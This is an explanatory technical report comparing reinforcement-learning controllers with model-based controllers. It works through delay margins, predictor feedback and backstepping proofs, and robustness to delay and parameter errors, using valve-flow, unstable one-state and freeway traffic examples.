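# Learned and model-based controllers under input delay, parameter uncertainty and noise

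## What are the two kinds of controller, and what do delay and noise do to them?

Control engineering studies how to make a physical system behave as its users want, such as holding a tank at a set temperature, keeping a drone level, or keeping a congested freeway moving. Engineers call the system, real or simulated, the *plant*, and the rule that turns measurements into commands the *controller*. The two main kinds of controller differ in how they are made. A *model-based controller* is derived from equations that describe the plant, often with a proof that the plant and controller together will settle down. A *learned controller*, or policy, is usually a neural network adjusted by trial and error, mostly in a simulator, through a method called reinforcement learning. Both kinds have to work even when the plant responds late, the plant differs from the one assumed, and the sensors make errors.

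A shower has all the basic parts of a control system: the valve and pipes are the plant, the bather is the controller, and the bather's skin is the sensor. The bather feels the water and keeps correcting the knob. This is *feedback*, in which each command depends on the measured outcome of earlier ones. Without feedback, a bather who turned the knob to a memorized mark and left it there would get cold water as soon as somebody opened another tap.

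*Stability and Control of Functional Differential Equations* models the bather as turning the knob at a rate proportional to how far the water is from comfortable. If the water responded at once, the temperature error $e$ would obey $de/dt = -ae$, where the positive number $a$ depends on how fast the bather turns the knob and how strongly the valve acts. A resting point is *stable* if small disturbances stay small, and *asymptotically stable* if they also die out. We can show that the comfortable temperature is asymptotically stable without solving the equation. Let $V = e^2$, which is zero at the comfortable temperature and positive everywhere else. Its rate of change is $2e \cdot de/dt = -2ae^2$, which is negative as long as any error remains, so $V$ shrinks toward zero. Engineers call such a $V$ a *Lyapunov function*. It is like the energy of a marble rolling in a bowl with friction, which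 keeps falling until the marble ends up at the bottom, whatever path it takes.

### Deriving a controller from equations

Siraskar (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Valves*, used a simple industrial process as a test case, the flow through a control valve, and Wafi (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation*, took it up again. Leaving aside its delay, the process has the transfer function $3.8163/(156.46s + 1)$, a shorthand in which $s$ stands for differentiation in time. Written out, with $u$ for the valve command and $y$ for the flow, it is

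$$156.46\,\frac{dy}{dt} = -y + 3.8163\,u.$$

If an operator raises the command by one unit and holds it, the flow eventually rises by 3.8163 units. About 63% of that rise happens in the first 156 seconds, the *time constant* of the process.

The simplest feedback law is proportional control, $u = K(r - y)$, where the command equals a gain $K$ times the gap between the target $r$ and the measured flow $y$. Under this law, the plant equation implies that the flow's deviation from its resting point decays at the rate $(1 + 3.8163K)/156.46$. The squared deviation is again a Lyapunov function for every positive $K$. The time constant falls from 156 seconds to 32 with a gain of 1, and to about 8 with a gain of 5. The flow also settles closer to the target, 21% short at gain 1 and 5% short at gain 5. According to these equations, raising the gain further would make the response still faster and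 the shortfall still smaller.

Larger plants need more elaborate methods, but the steps come in the same order. For linear plants, one calculation can give both the control law and the proof that it is stable. The designer picks a cost that adds up squared deviations and squared commands over all future time, then solves a matrix equation for the law that minimizes it. This law is called the linear quadratic regulator. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, point out that the smallest achievable remaining cost is a Lyapunov function, because it drops at every step by exactly the cost just incurred.

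Nonlinear plants have no general recipe of this kind. Vernade and colleagues write that finding a Lyapunov function for them is hard and takes skill and experience, and that much of the research on adaptive control (controllers that retune themselves while running) has gone into constructing such functions. Backstepping is one systematic method that transforms the plant, step by step or through an integral, into a system whose stability is easy to show. For a known delay, the designer can add predictor feedback, which bases each command on the state the model predicts for the moment that command takes effect.

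### Training a controller in a simulator

Reinforcement learning searches for a control policy instead of deriving one. At each time step, the policy receives an observation and issues a command, and the simulator returns the next observation and a number called the *reward*. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to a stopping point. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. The *value* of a state is the expected sum from that state onward.

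In Siraskar's valve controller, for example, the network received the flow, the error and the accumulated error. Its reward was the reciprocal of the absolute error, with a fixed penalty whenever the flow left its permitted range. Each episode had a random starting flow and a random target that stayed constant throughout. Hundreds of training attempts failed to produce a stable controller. Training settled quickly once Siraskar set the simulator's delay to zero. Siraskar then raised the delay and the valve friction in six stages, from 0.1 seconds and a tenth of the friction to the full 2.5 seconds and full friction. The whole course took 8,430 episodes and 39 hours.

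A reinforcement learning algorithm needs no model of the plant, in that it never has to solve the plant's equations, but the finished controller is much less independent of a model. Siraskar concedes that without access to the physical plant, the designer must build a simulator as accurate as possible, which reintroduces the equations. A learned controller can therefore have the same modelling errors as a derived one.

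Both valve studies used the training algorithm *deep deterministic policy gradient* (DDPG), which Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues introduced in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) for tasks where commands vary continuously. It trains two networks. The actor maps an observation to a command, and the critic estimates the value of giving that command in that state. The algorithm stores past transitions in a large replay buffer and trains on random batches from it. It fits the critic to the observed reward plus the estimated value of what came next, then shifts the actor toward commands with higher estimated values. It also adds random noise to the commands during training so that it tries new actions. Training can diverge because the critic's targets depend on the critic itself. To prevent this, Lillicrap and colleagues compute the targets from slowly updated copies of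 both networks. They also state that using neural networks removes the guarantee of convergence.

*Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, works in rounds. The current policy, which picks its commands partly at random, runs in the simulator and produces a fresh batch of experience. For each command the algorithm estimates the advantage $A$, meaning how much better the command turned out than the policy's average in that state. It then makes good commands more likely and bad ones less likely, within a limit. If $\rho$ is the ratio of a command's new probability to its old one, PPO maximizes the average of

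$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where "clip" cuts $\rho$ off at the ends of the interval. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective offers nothing for making a good command more than 20% likelier in a single round. On seven simulated robot tasks with a million training steps each, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best result 1.

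Neither algorithm produces a Lyapunov function for the plant and policy together. This gap is separate from the one Lillicrap and colleagues mention, because training can converge to a policy that destabilizes the real plant.

### Four troubles that go by similar names

Papers on robustness tend to speak of "uncertainty", "disturbance" and "noise" rather loosely. The flow process helps to keep four things apart. Let the true plant and the measurement $z$ be

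$$T\,\frac{dy}{dt} = -y + k\,u(t-\tau), \qquad z = y + n.$$

*Input delay* is the time $\tau$ between the controller issuing a command and that command acting on the plant. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) distinguishes it from observation delay, where the measurement is old, and from delays that vary at random, as they do on a shared network. In a linear loop, constant delays can be added into a single delay, so their location does not affect the stability calculations below. A known delay is a different problem from a *delay mismatch*, the gap between the actual delay and the one the controller was built for. Mismatch can appear after installation. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) lists actuator faults, worn components and environmental conditions among the sources of additional delay.

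*Constant parameter error* means that $k$ or $T$ has a fixed value different from the assumed one, such as a $k$ of 4.6 when the designer assumed 3.8. A 20% error in $k$ is a 20% error for slow and fast signals alike, but the effect of a delay mismatch depends on frequency. Wafi treats plant mismatch and delay mismatch separately, and shows that a delay error of $\Delta$ seconds gives a relative error of $2|\sin(\omega\Delta/2)|$ at angular frequency $\omega$. For $\Delta = 5$ seconds, this is about 12% at 0.024 radians per second and 60% at 0.12, so the same delay error affects a fast controller much more.

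*Randomly varying parameters* are a $k$ or $T$ that changes while the controller is running. Proving stability for each constant value in a range does not necessarily establish it for a parameter that varies within that range. Similarly, training in simulation exposes a policy to this variation only if $k$ changes during an episode. If the simulator draws a new $k$ only at the start, the error in $k$ stays constant within each episode.

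*Sensor noise*, $n$, is measurement error that affects the flow only through the controller's response. Under proportional control the command contains the term $-Kn$, so with a gain of 5, a measurement error of one unit causes an unwanted change of five units in the valve command. Siraskar's test bench can inject random signals separately at the reference, the valve command and the plant's output. All three are called noise, but only a signal at the output resembles sensor noise in this sense.

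### Why delay destabilizes a loop

A feedback controller reduces a disturbance by subtracting a correction from it, but a late correction can amplify the disturbance. Suppose there is a slow sinusoidal ripple in the flow. The controller responds to it and the plant responds to the controller, producing a correcting ripple that arrives late and may be larger or smaller than the original. If it arrives half a cycle (180 degrees) late, it reinforces the original ripple instead of opposing it. The ripple then sustains itself if the correction is the same size as the original, and grows if the correction is larger.

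Two quantities describe how far a loop is from this point. The *crossover frequency* $\omega_c$ is the frequency at which the returning ripple has the same size as the original. The *phase margin* is the further lag at that frequency which would bring the total to 180 degrees. A pure delay of $\tau$ seconds leaves the size of a ripple unchanged and adds a lag of $\omega\tau$ radians. It therefore uses up the phase margin when $\omega_c\tau$ equals it, which gives the formula in the teaching text *Delay and delay margin*:

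$$\text{delay margin} = \frac{\text{phase margin}}{\omega_c}.$$

The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) traces the concept to Anderson and Moore in 1971. When a loop has several crossover frequencies, the textbook uses the smallest of the resulting values.

For the flow process under proportional control, the returning ripple has the relative size $3.8163K/\sqrt{1 + (156.46\,\omega)^2}$ and a lag of $\arctan(156.46\,\omega)$. Setting the size to 1 gives

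$$\omega_c = \frac{\sqrt{(3.8163K)^2 - 1}}{156.46}.$$

With $K = 1$, the crossover frequency is 0.0235 radians per second. The phase lag at that frequency is 74.8 degrees, which leaves a phase margin of 105.2 degrees, or 1.836 radians. Dividing the margin in radians by the crossover frequency gives a delay margin of 78 seconds. With $K = 5$, the crossover frequency is 0.122 radians per second, the phase margin is 93.0 degrees, or 1.623 radians, and the delay margin is 13.3 seconds.

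| Gain $K$ | Time constant without delay | Shortfall from target | Phase margin | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80 s | 51% | no crossover | unlimited |
| 1 | 32 s | 21% | 105° | 78 s |
| 2 | 18 s | 12% | 98° | 35 s |
| 5 | 7.8 s | 5% | 93° | 13 s |
| 10 | 4.0 s | 2.6% | 92° | 6.6 s |

The phase margin hardly changes down the table. Nearly all of the loss in delay tolerance comes from the higher crossover frequency. A faster loop completes each cycle in less time, so the same delay takes up a larger fraction of the cycle. Below a gain of 0.26, a ripple always returns smaller than it started, so no delay can destabilize the loop, but the flow then gets at most halfway to its target.

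Delay also limits how high the gain can be. The *gain margin* is the factor by which the loop's gain can change before the loop becomes unstable. It is infinite for a first-order process without delay, as the companion text *Stability margins* shows. With the 2.5-second delay of Siraskar's process, the loop becomes unstable at a gain of about 26, so a controller with gain 5 has a gain margin of about 5.

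These margins each assume that only one thing is wrong. If the real $k$ is 20% higher than the designer thought, the loop with $K = 5$ behaves like one with $K = 6$, and its delay margin shrinks from 13.3 to 11.0 seconds. Combined errors can do more harm in other loops. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) gives an example with 45 degrees of phase margin, whose gain alone can double or fall to a fifth without destabilizing it, but which a small simultaneous error in gain and phase can destabilize. According to the paper, simple hand-designed controllers rarely have this weakness, but automated optimization over a rich class of controllers can produce it. That warning was about computer-aided linear design, but it may also apply to neural networks, which are a far richer class of controllers.

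A plant that is unstable without control is even harder to stabilize under delay. For $dy/dt = \rho y$ with positive $\rho$, *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (2025) shows that every proportional feedback fails before the delay reaches $1/\rho$ seconds. Lowering the gain does not help, because the plant needs a minimum gain to be stable even without delay.

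With a delay, the error in the shower's temperature obeys $de/dt = -a\,e(t-\tau)$. When the water at the head reaches the right temperature, the bather is still responding to the error from some seconds ago. At such moments $e^2$ can rise, so the Lyapunov argument no longer holds, and once $a\tau$ exceeds $\pi/2$ the hot and cold swings grow. This happens because, according to *Stability and Control of Functional Differential Equations*, the temperature at the head no longer describes the state of the system. Describing the state requires the temperature of the water all along the pipe, which is equivalent to a record of the recent commands that have yet to reach the head.

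### What "robust" and "guarantee" mean

Calling a controller robust has a definite meaning only when we specify what it is robust to, and up to what size. For example, the loop with gain 1 is robust to delays below 78 seconds. An optimal controller is not necessarily robust. Vernade and colleagues remark that the control literature is full of designs that are optimal for the assumed plant but unusable in practice because they lack robust stability.

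A *guarantee* holds for every case that its assumptions cover. The calculation above covers every constant delay from zero up to the margin, including those never simulated, but it assumes a linear plant with exactly the stated parameters. It therefore does not cover Siraskar's valve, which sticks until the command differs from its position by more than 8.4 units. A *test* covers only the cases tried, but these can include the sticking valve, the noise and anything else in the simulator. Vernade and colleagues see a difference in research culture here, with control theorists expecting a formal certificate and reinforcement-learning researchers expecting good scores on shared benchmarks. Those scores are usually averages, which reveal little about the worst case, and the worst case matters more for safety.

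After training, Siraskar fitted linear models to the recorded behaviour of the network and of the valve process, and computed a gain margin of 10.9 decibels (a factor of 3.5) and a phase margin of 68 degrees. These margins apply to the fitted models. Because the plant model fitted well, at 97%, they are informative about operation near the recorded conditions, but they don't guarantee the network's stability. Wafi states that the formula for a linear stability margin can be applied only to a justified linear approximation of a neural policy around a resting point, and that DDPG training alone doesn't guarantee stability once the policy is running on a plant.

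## How does a model-based controller compensate for a known delay?

Lowering the gain lets a loop tolerate more delay but slows the loop's response. A designer who knows the plant's equations and the length of the delay can instead use *predictor feedback*, which calculates the state the plant will be in when a command arrives and computes the command for that state.

### Predictor feedback for a linear plant

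Oliveira (2026), in *Extremum Seeking Control*, derives the method in a few lines for the plant

$$\dot X(t) = AX(t) + BU(t-D).$$

$X$ lists the numbers that describe the plant's state, $\dot X$ is its rate of change, $U$ is the command and $D$ is the delay. The matrix $A$ describes how the state changes without a command, and $B$ describes how a command affects that change. The designer first ignores the delay and picks a gain $K$ for which $U = KX$ stabilizes the plant, for instance by solving the linear quadratic regulator problem. The delay-free loop then obeys $\dot X = (A+BK)X$, and any deviation decays to zero.

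The delayed plant would behave in the same way if the command arriving at time $t$ were $KX(t)$, that is, if $U(t-D) = KX(t)$. Moving everything forward by $D$ seconds gives $U(t) = KX(t+D)$. This seems to require knowledge of the future. However, nothing the controller does now can affect the plant during the next $D$ seconds. The present state and the commands already on their way fix what happens in that time, and the plant equation can be solved for the result:

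$$X(t+D) = e^{AD}X(t) + \int_0^D e^{A\sigma}B\,U(t-\sigma)\,d\sigma.$$

The first term is the state the plant would reach after $D$ seconds if no commands arrived. The matrix exponential $e^{AD}$ is the matrix version of the growth or decay factor for a single number. For the valve-controlled flow process, with its time constant of 156 seconds and delay of 2.5 seconds, the factor is 0.984, so the flow barely drifts. For a plant whose deviations grow at a rate of 1 per second, a delay of 1.5 seconds gives a factor of 4.48.

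The integral adds up the effects of the commands in transit. A command issued $\sigma$ seconds ago still needs $D-\sigma$ seconds to reach the plant, which leaves it $\sigma$ seconds to act before the moment of interest, $t+D$. The matrix $B$ turns the command into a push, and $e^{A\sigma}$ carries that push forward over the remaining time. Multiplying the whole prediction by $K$ gives the control law

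$$U(t) = Ke^{AD}X(t) + K\int_0^D e^{A\sigma}B\,U(t-\sigma)\,d\sigma.$$

The right-hand side contains only the current measurement and the controller's log of past commands, so a computer can evaluate it. From time $D$ onward, the plant follows $\dot X = (A+BK)X$ exactly, as if there were no delay. Until then, as Oliveira points out, it responds to the commands that were already in transit at the start.

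The law dates from 1979 to 1982, when Manitius and Olbrot, Kwon and Pearson, and Artstein published versions of it. *Nonlinear Predictor Feedback for Input-Affine Systems with Distributed Input Delays* (2016) gives *finite spectrum assignment*, *receding horizon approach* and *model reduction* as older names for it. The first name comes from the predictor's effect on the loop's modes, each of which has its own frequency and rate of growth or decay. A loop with a delay normally has infinitely many modes, but the predictor leaves only the finite number belonging to $A+BK$. *Compensation of Input/Output Delays for Retarded Systems by Sequential Predictors* (2026) describes Artstein's method as a generalization of the Smith predictor, an earlier scheme from the process industries. The paper also notes that several later results apply only to limited delays because their feedback keeps no memory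 of past commands.

### An unstable plant with one state

The difference that memory makes is easy to calculate for the plant

$$\dot X(t) = X(t) + U(t-D).$$

Without control, a deviation grows by a factor of 2.72 every second. With the feedback $U = -2X$ and no delay, $\dot X = -X$, so the deviation shrinks by the same factor every second.

With a delay, the same feedback gives $\dot X(t) = X(t) - 2X(t-D)$. At the edge of stability this loop sustains an oscillation of constant size, $X = \cos\omega t$. Substituting that into the equation and matching the sine and cosine terms gives two conditions, $2\cos\omega D = 1$ and $2\sin\omega D = \omega$. The first gives $\omega D = \pi/3$ and the second then gives $\omega = \sqrt 3$, so the limit is

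$$D = \frac{\pi}{3\sqrt 3} \approx 0.605 \text{ seconds}.$$

For $U = -kX$, the same calculation gives a delay limit of $\arccos(1/k)/\sqrt{k^2-1}$. This limit rises toward one second as $k$ falls toward 1, the minimum gain, so no constant gain works once the delay reaches one second.

For a delay of 1.5 seconds, the predictor law is

$$U(t) = -2\left[4.48\,X(t) + \int_0^{1.5} e^{\sigma}\,U(t-\sigma)\,d\sigma\right].$$

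Suppose the plant starts at $X = 1$ with no commands in transit. The first command is $-2 \times 4.48 = -8.96$. Half a second later the state has grown to 1.65, and drift alone would take it to 7.39 by the time a command issued at that moment reaches the plant. The commands issued during that half second will remove 4.67 of this, leaving 2.72, so the controller issues $-2 \times 2.72 = -5.44$. Without the integral, it would issue $-14.8$ and correct the same error twice.

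Meanwhile the state grows to 4.48 at 1.5 seconds, when the first command reaches the plant. It then decays as $\dot X = -X$ and returns to its starting value at 3 seconds. No controller, derived or learned, could have prevented the growth, because no command issued after the start could reach the plant sooner.

| Delay | Constant gains $k$ that stabilize the plant | Peak state with predictor | First command |
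|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 1 to 5.7 | 1.28 | −2.6 |
| 0.5 s | 1 to 2.5 | 1.65 | −3.3 |
| 0.9 s | 1 to 1.17 | 2.46 | −4.9 |
| 1.5 s | none | 4.48 | −9.0 |
| 3 s | none | 20.1 | −40.2 |

In principle, the predictor works for any delay $D$, but the peak and the first command both grow exponentially with $D$. The physical limits of a real plant therefore set a maximum delay.

### The delay as a transport equation

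As with the delayed shower, the squared deviation can't be a Lyapunov function here, because $X^2$ rises from 1 to 20 in the first 1.5 seconds. A Lyapunov function here also has to include the commands in transit.

We can picture the commands travelling to the plant along a pipe, like the water in the shower. Let $\xi$ be the travel time a command still has ahead of it, from $D$ at the controller's end to 0 at the plant's end, and let $u(\xi,t)$ be the command at that point in the pipe. The pipe then obeys

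$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = \frac{\partial u}{\partial \xi}, \qquad u(D,t) = U(t),$$

and the plant receives $u(0,t) = U(t-D)$. This is a *transport equation*, one of the simplest partial differential equations (equations that involve rates of change in more than one variable). It is exactly equivalent to the delay. The advantage of writing the delay this way is that backstepping works on such equations.

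*Backstepping for Partial Differential Equations* (Vazquez, Auriol and colleagues, 2024) traces backstepping to plants in which the command acts through a chain of variables, as when a motor's torque changes a robot arm's velocity and the velocity changes its position. The designer first stabilizes the position as if the velocity could be commanded directly, then steps back along the chain and chooses the torque that makes the velocity follow the required value. A pipe is like a chain of infinitely many variables, so the steps merge into an integral. Krstic and Smyshlyaev first applied the method to actuator and sensor delays in 2008.

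For partial differential equations, Vazquez and colleagues list three ingredients: a stable target system, a reversible transformation that turns the original system into the target, and a set of equations for the weights (*kernels*) in that transformation. With a delayed input, the kernels can be written out explicitly, and the transformation is

$$w(\xi,t) = u(\xi,t) - K\left[e^{A\xi}X(t) + \int_0^{\xi} e^{A(\xi-y)}Bu(y,t)\,dy\right].$$

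The bracket is the predicted state $X(t+\xi)$ at the moment when the command at $\xi$ will arrive. So $w$ is the error in each command in transit, meaning the difference between that command and the one the delay-free law would want on arrival. Requiring new commands to have no error, $w(D,t) = 0$, reproduces the predictor law. In the new variables, the plant and the pipe become

$$\dot X = (A+BK)X + Bw(0,t), \qquad \frac{\partial w}{\partial t} = \frac{\partial w}{\partial \xi}, \qquad w(D,t) = 0.$$

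In the target system, a stable plant receives a disturbance $w(0,t)$ from the old commands, the last of which reaches the plant after $D$ seconds.

### The Lyapunov proof

For the plant with one state and $K=-2$, the first equation of the target system is $\dot X = -X + w(0,t)$. A suitable Lyapunov function is

$$V = X^2 + \int_0^D (1+\xi)\,w(\xi,t)^2\,d\xi.$$

Mathematicians call it a *functional*, because it depends on the whole contents of the pipe. Its first part changes at the rate

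$$-2X^2 + 2Xw(0,t) \;\le\; -X^2 + w(0,t)^2.$$

For the second part, replacing $\partial w/\partial t$ by $\partial w/\partial\xi$ and integrating by parts gives the rate

$$(1+D)\,w(D,t)^2 - w(0,t)^2 - \int_0^D w^2\,d\xi.$$

The control law makes the first of these terms zero. When the two rates are added, the positive $w(0,t)^2$ from the plant and the negative one from the pipe cancel. Since the weight $1+\xi$ is never more than $1+D$, this leaves

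$$\dot V \;\le\; -X^2 - \int_0^D w^2\,d\xi \;\le\; -\frac{V}{1+D}.$$

The last inequality yields exponential stability because it means that $V$ falls at a rate of at least a fixed fraction of its current value, so $V(t) \le V(0)\,e^{-t/(1+D)}$.

In the example with a delay of 1.5 seconds, $V$ starts at 80.3, nearly all of it in the pipe, because the empty pipe holds none of the commands the plant will need. By 1.5 seconds $V$ has fallen to 20.1, although $X^2$ has risen from 1 to 20.1. The proof guarantees a decay rate of only 0.4 per second for $V$, but the actual rate is 2 per second once the pipe contains only correct commands.

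With several states, the designer replaces $X^2$ with $X^TPX$, finding the matrix $P$ by solving a linear equation, and multiplies the integral by a sufficiently large constant. The rest of the argument is unchanged.

The result still has to be translated back from $w$ to the real commands. The inverse transformation is

$$u(\xi,t) = w(\xi,t) + K\left[e^{(A+BK)\xi}X(t) + \int_0^{\xi} e^{(A+BK)(\xi-y)}Bw(y,t)\,dy\right].$$

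Neither transformation can turn a small quantity into an arbitrarily large one, so if $X$ and $w$ decay exponentially, then $X$ and $u$ do too. If $N(t)$ measures the combined size of the state and the commands in transit, the theorem reads

$$N(t) \le C_1 e^{-C_2 t}N(0).$$

Vazquez and colleagues call $C_1$ the overshoot coefficient and $C_2$ the decay rate. In the example, $C_1$ is at least 4.48, so a plant can be exponentially stable in this sense and still leave its safe range before the first command arrives.

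### Nonlinear plants

For a nonlinear plant, $\dot X = f(X(t), U(t-D))$, there is no matrix exponential to carry the state forward. Bhan, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Operators for Predictor Feedback Control of Nonlinear Delay Systems*, write the prediction as

$$P(t) = X(t) + \int_{t-D}^{t} f\big(P(\theta),U(\theta)\big)\,d\theta,$$

and the command as $U = \kappa(P)$, where $\kappa$ is a law that stabilizes the plant without delay. Since $P$ appears on both sides, the formula is an equation to solve. In practice a computer starts from the measured state and runs the plant's equations forward through the log of past commands. Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, use the same forward integration, and stress the property that makes it useful, which is that the predicted state obeys the plant's equations without the delay.

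The proof also applies here. The error of a command in transit becomes $w = u - \kappa(p)$, where $p$ is the predicted state when the command arrives, and $w$ again leaves the delay line within $D$ seconds. Bhan and colleagues restate a theorem that Krstic proved in 2010 under three assumptions about the plant.

The first assumption is *forward completeness*, which means that the state stays finite at all times whatever the commands. The plant $\dot X = X^2 + U(t-D)$ violates it. Starting from $X=1$ with no commands in transit, its state is $1/(1-t)$, which becomes infinite at one second, before the first command arrives if the delay is longer than that. The second assumption is that $\kappa$ stabilizes the delay-free plant from every starting state. The third is *input-to-state stability*, which means that a bounded error in the commands causes only a bounded deviation in the stabilized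 plant. Under these assumptions, the state and the commands in transit go to zero from any initial condition, although the theorem doesn't guarantee an exponential rate. *Backstepping Transformation of Input Delay Nonlinear Systems* (Bresch-Pietri and Krstic, 2013) makes the stronger assumption that the delay-free loop is exponentially stable.

The controller has to recompute the prediction for every new command, which can take a lot of computation. Bhan and colleagues train a neural network to approximate the prediction, and on a simulated five-link robot arm it ran orders of magnitude faster than the standard numerical methods. The guarantee is weaker, however. The starting state has to lie within a range that the training covered, and the plant settles only near its target, at a distance that depends on the network's error.

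*Reduced-Order Backstepping Control of Nonlinear Mechanical Systems with Input Delay* (Asadi and Sharma, 2026) instead approximates the pipe's contents by a sum of $N$ polynomials, then applies backstepping. The position error determines a desired velocity, the velocity error determines a desired torque at the plant's end of the pipe, and the torque error determines the command's rate of change. The paper proves exponential stability for the approximate pipe. In that pipe, a change at the controller's end has an immediate effect of relative size $1/N$ at the plant's end, and the control law depends on this effect. A real delay has no immediate effect, so the stability result does not carry over to the original plant without a further argument about the approximation error.

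The transport picture also covers delays that vary or are unknown. In *Multi-layer Predictor Feedback Design for Nonlinear Integro-Differential Equations with State-dependent Input Delays* (2026), the speed of travel through the pipe depends on the plant's recent states, and the transformed system has the same structure as before. For an unknown delay, Bresch-Pietri and Krstic give the pipe a fixed length and an unknown speed $1/D$. *Data-Driven Safe Output Regulation of Strict-Feedback Linear Systems with Input Delay* (2026) cites designs that estimate the delay while the controller runs.

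### Freeway traffic with delayed commands

Freeway traffic is a plant that is also spread out in space. In dense traffic, small disturbances grow into stop-and-go waves that travel backward along the road. Qi, Mo and Krstic (2021), in *Delay-Compensated Distributed PDE Control of Traffic with Connected/Automated Vehicles*, suppress these waves by adjusting the time gap that vehicles with adaptive cruise control keep to the vehicle in front. A control centre chooses the time gap for each position on the road, and the command takes $D$ seconds to reach the vehicles. The paper's coefficients correspond to such vehicles making up about 15% of the traffic.

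The plant is the Aw-Rascle-Zhang model, a pair of partial differential equations for the density and speed of traffic. One equation conserves the number of vehicles. The other adjusts the speed toward a value that depends on the density and the time gap, with a time constant of 2 seconds for automated vehicles and 60 seconds for human drivers.

Qi and colleagues linearize both equations around a steady flow of 1,200 vehicles per hour at about 11 km/h. They then combine the deviations in density and speed into a variable $z$ that travels downstream with the traffic. The speed deviation $v$ travels upstream. With $U(x,t)$ for the change in time gap commanded at position $x$, the equations become

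$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial t} = -c_1\frac{\partial z}{\partial x} - c_3e^{c_2x}U(x,t-D),$$

$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial t} = c_4\frac{\partial v}{\partial x} - c_5e^{-c_2x}z - c_6U(x,t-D).$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_4$ are the two travel speeds, 3.1 and 3.6 metres per second. The instability comes from a loop between the two waves. The $c_5$ term lets $z$ disturb $v$ all along the road, and when $v$ reaches the entrance, where the inflow is fixed, it creates new $z$. Without a delay, the command

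$$U = \frac{kv - c_5e^{-c_2x}z}{c_6}$$

would break the loop by cancelling the $c_5$ term, and would also damp $v$ at a chosen rate $k$.

Qi and colleagues keep track of the commands in transit to each position on the road, and base the command on the predicted $z$ and $v$. Because traffic waves move along the road while the commands are in transit, what happens at position $x$ in $D$ seconds depends on the present traffic between $c_1D$ metres upstream and $c_4D$ metres downstream, and on the recent commands to that stretch. Near the entrance or exit, this stretch would extend past the end of the road, so the control law has three formulas: one for the first $c_1D$ metres, one for the last $c_4D$ metres, which also uses the speed measured at the exit, and one for everything in between. With a delay of 4 seconds on a 1,000-metre road, the two end zones are about 12 and 14 metres long. The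 design requires that they don't overlap, or $(c_1+c_4)D < L$, where $L$ is the length of the road.

The stability proof follows the same pattern as for a single state, using a weighted sum of squares of $z$, $v$ and the errors in the pipes. It establishes exponential stability for the linearized equations. For the full nonlinear model, the evidence is a simulation in which the controller removed the waves using time gaps between 0.8 and 2.2 seconds, a range typical of adaptive cruise control.

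### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee for a linear plant depends on these conditions:

- The plant follows the equations used for the prediction, and nothing else disturbs it. The predictor can't foresee a disturbance, and the error builds up over the whole delay. In the example with one state, a constant push of size $d$ would leave the delay-free loop off target by $d$. With a delay of 1.5 seconds and a predictor, the offset is about $8d$.
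- The designer knows the delay. Kiss and colleagues write that in practice engineers seldom know either the delay or the dynamics exactly, which makes the tolerance for a wrong delay or wrong parameters a separate question.
- The controller measures the complete current state without error. In the example, a measurement error of one unit changes the command by 9 units, compared with 2 units in the delay-free loop. On the freeway, this condition means knowing the density and speed at every point of the road. If sensors cover only part of the state, an estimator has to supply the rest, and the proof has to include it.
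- The plant is linear, or stays close enough to the operating point for the linearized equations to describe it. The theorem for nonlinear plants drops this condition, but adds forward completeness and input-to-state stability.
- The actuator can deliver whatever the formula calls for. Suppose that in the example it can deliver at most 5 units in either direction. The state reaches 4.48 before the first command arrives, and a push of 5 can still bring it back. With a limit of 4 units, the state would go on growing under any controller. The largest initial deviation that any controller can correct is $e^{-D}$ times the actuator's limit, which is 22% of the limit for a delay of 1.5 seconds and 5% for a delay of 3 seconds.

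## How much error in the model can such a controller tolerate?

The error that predictor feedback can tolerate in the assumed plant and delay depends mostly on how fast the plant diverges without control and how long the delay is. For a plant with one state, we can calculate the limits.

### A wrong delay in the one-state plant

Let the plant be $\dot X = aX + U(t-D)$, and suppose the controller applies the predictor law for $U=-kX$ with an assumed delay $\hat D$:

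$$U(t) = -k\left[e^{a\hat D}X(t) + \int_0^{\hat D} e^{a\sigma}U(t-\sigma)\,d\sigma\right].$$

To find out whether deviations die away, we look for solutions proportional to $e^{st}$. The loop is stable if every possible $s$ has a negative real part. With $X = e^{st}$, the plant equation requires $U = (s-a)e^{sD}e^{st}$. Putting both into the control law and working out the integral gives the *characteristic equation*

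$$s - a + k + k\,e^{a\hat D}\left(e^{-sD} - e^{-s\hat D}\right) = 0.$$

*Delay-Robustness of Linear Predictor Feedback Without Restriction on Delay Rate* (Karafyllis and Krstic, 2012) gives the same equation for plants with any number of states. The limits below are this report's own calculations from that equation, except where a source is named.

If the assumed delay is right, the bracket vanishes and the only solution is $s = -(k-a)$, the decay rate of the delay-free loop. If it is wrong, the controller treats some recent commands as delivered when they are still in transit, or the reverse. The factor $ke^{a\hat D}$ multiplies this error. It is 8.96 in the earlier example, where $a=1$, $k=2$ and $\hat D = 1.5$ seconds.

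As the error grows from zero, the loop can lose stability only by passing through a sustained oscillation, $s = i\omega$. At that point the bracket has the size $2|\sin(\omega(D-\hat D)/2)|$, which is at most $|\omega|\,|D-\hat D|$. The remaining terms, $i\omega + k - a$, have a size greater than $|\omega|$. The two parts therefore cannot cancel, and the loop stays stable, as long as

$$|D-\hat D| < \frac{e^{-a\hat D}}{k}.$$

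In the example, this limit is 0.11 seconds. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the true limit could be larger. Solving the characteristic equation numerically gives 0.116 seconds in either direction, so the simple formula is only slightly conservative here. If the real delay is 1.62 seconds instead of 1.5, the state oscillates with growing amplitude and a period of about 1.5 seconds.

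Karafyllis and Krstic also cover a delay that fluctuates arbitrarily within a band around the assumed value. Applying their bound for one state to the same plant gives the last column of this table.

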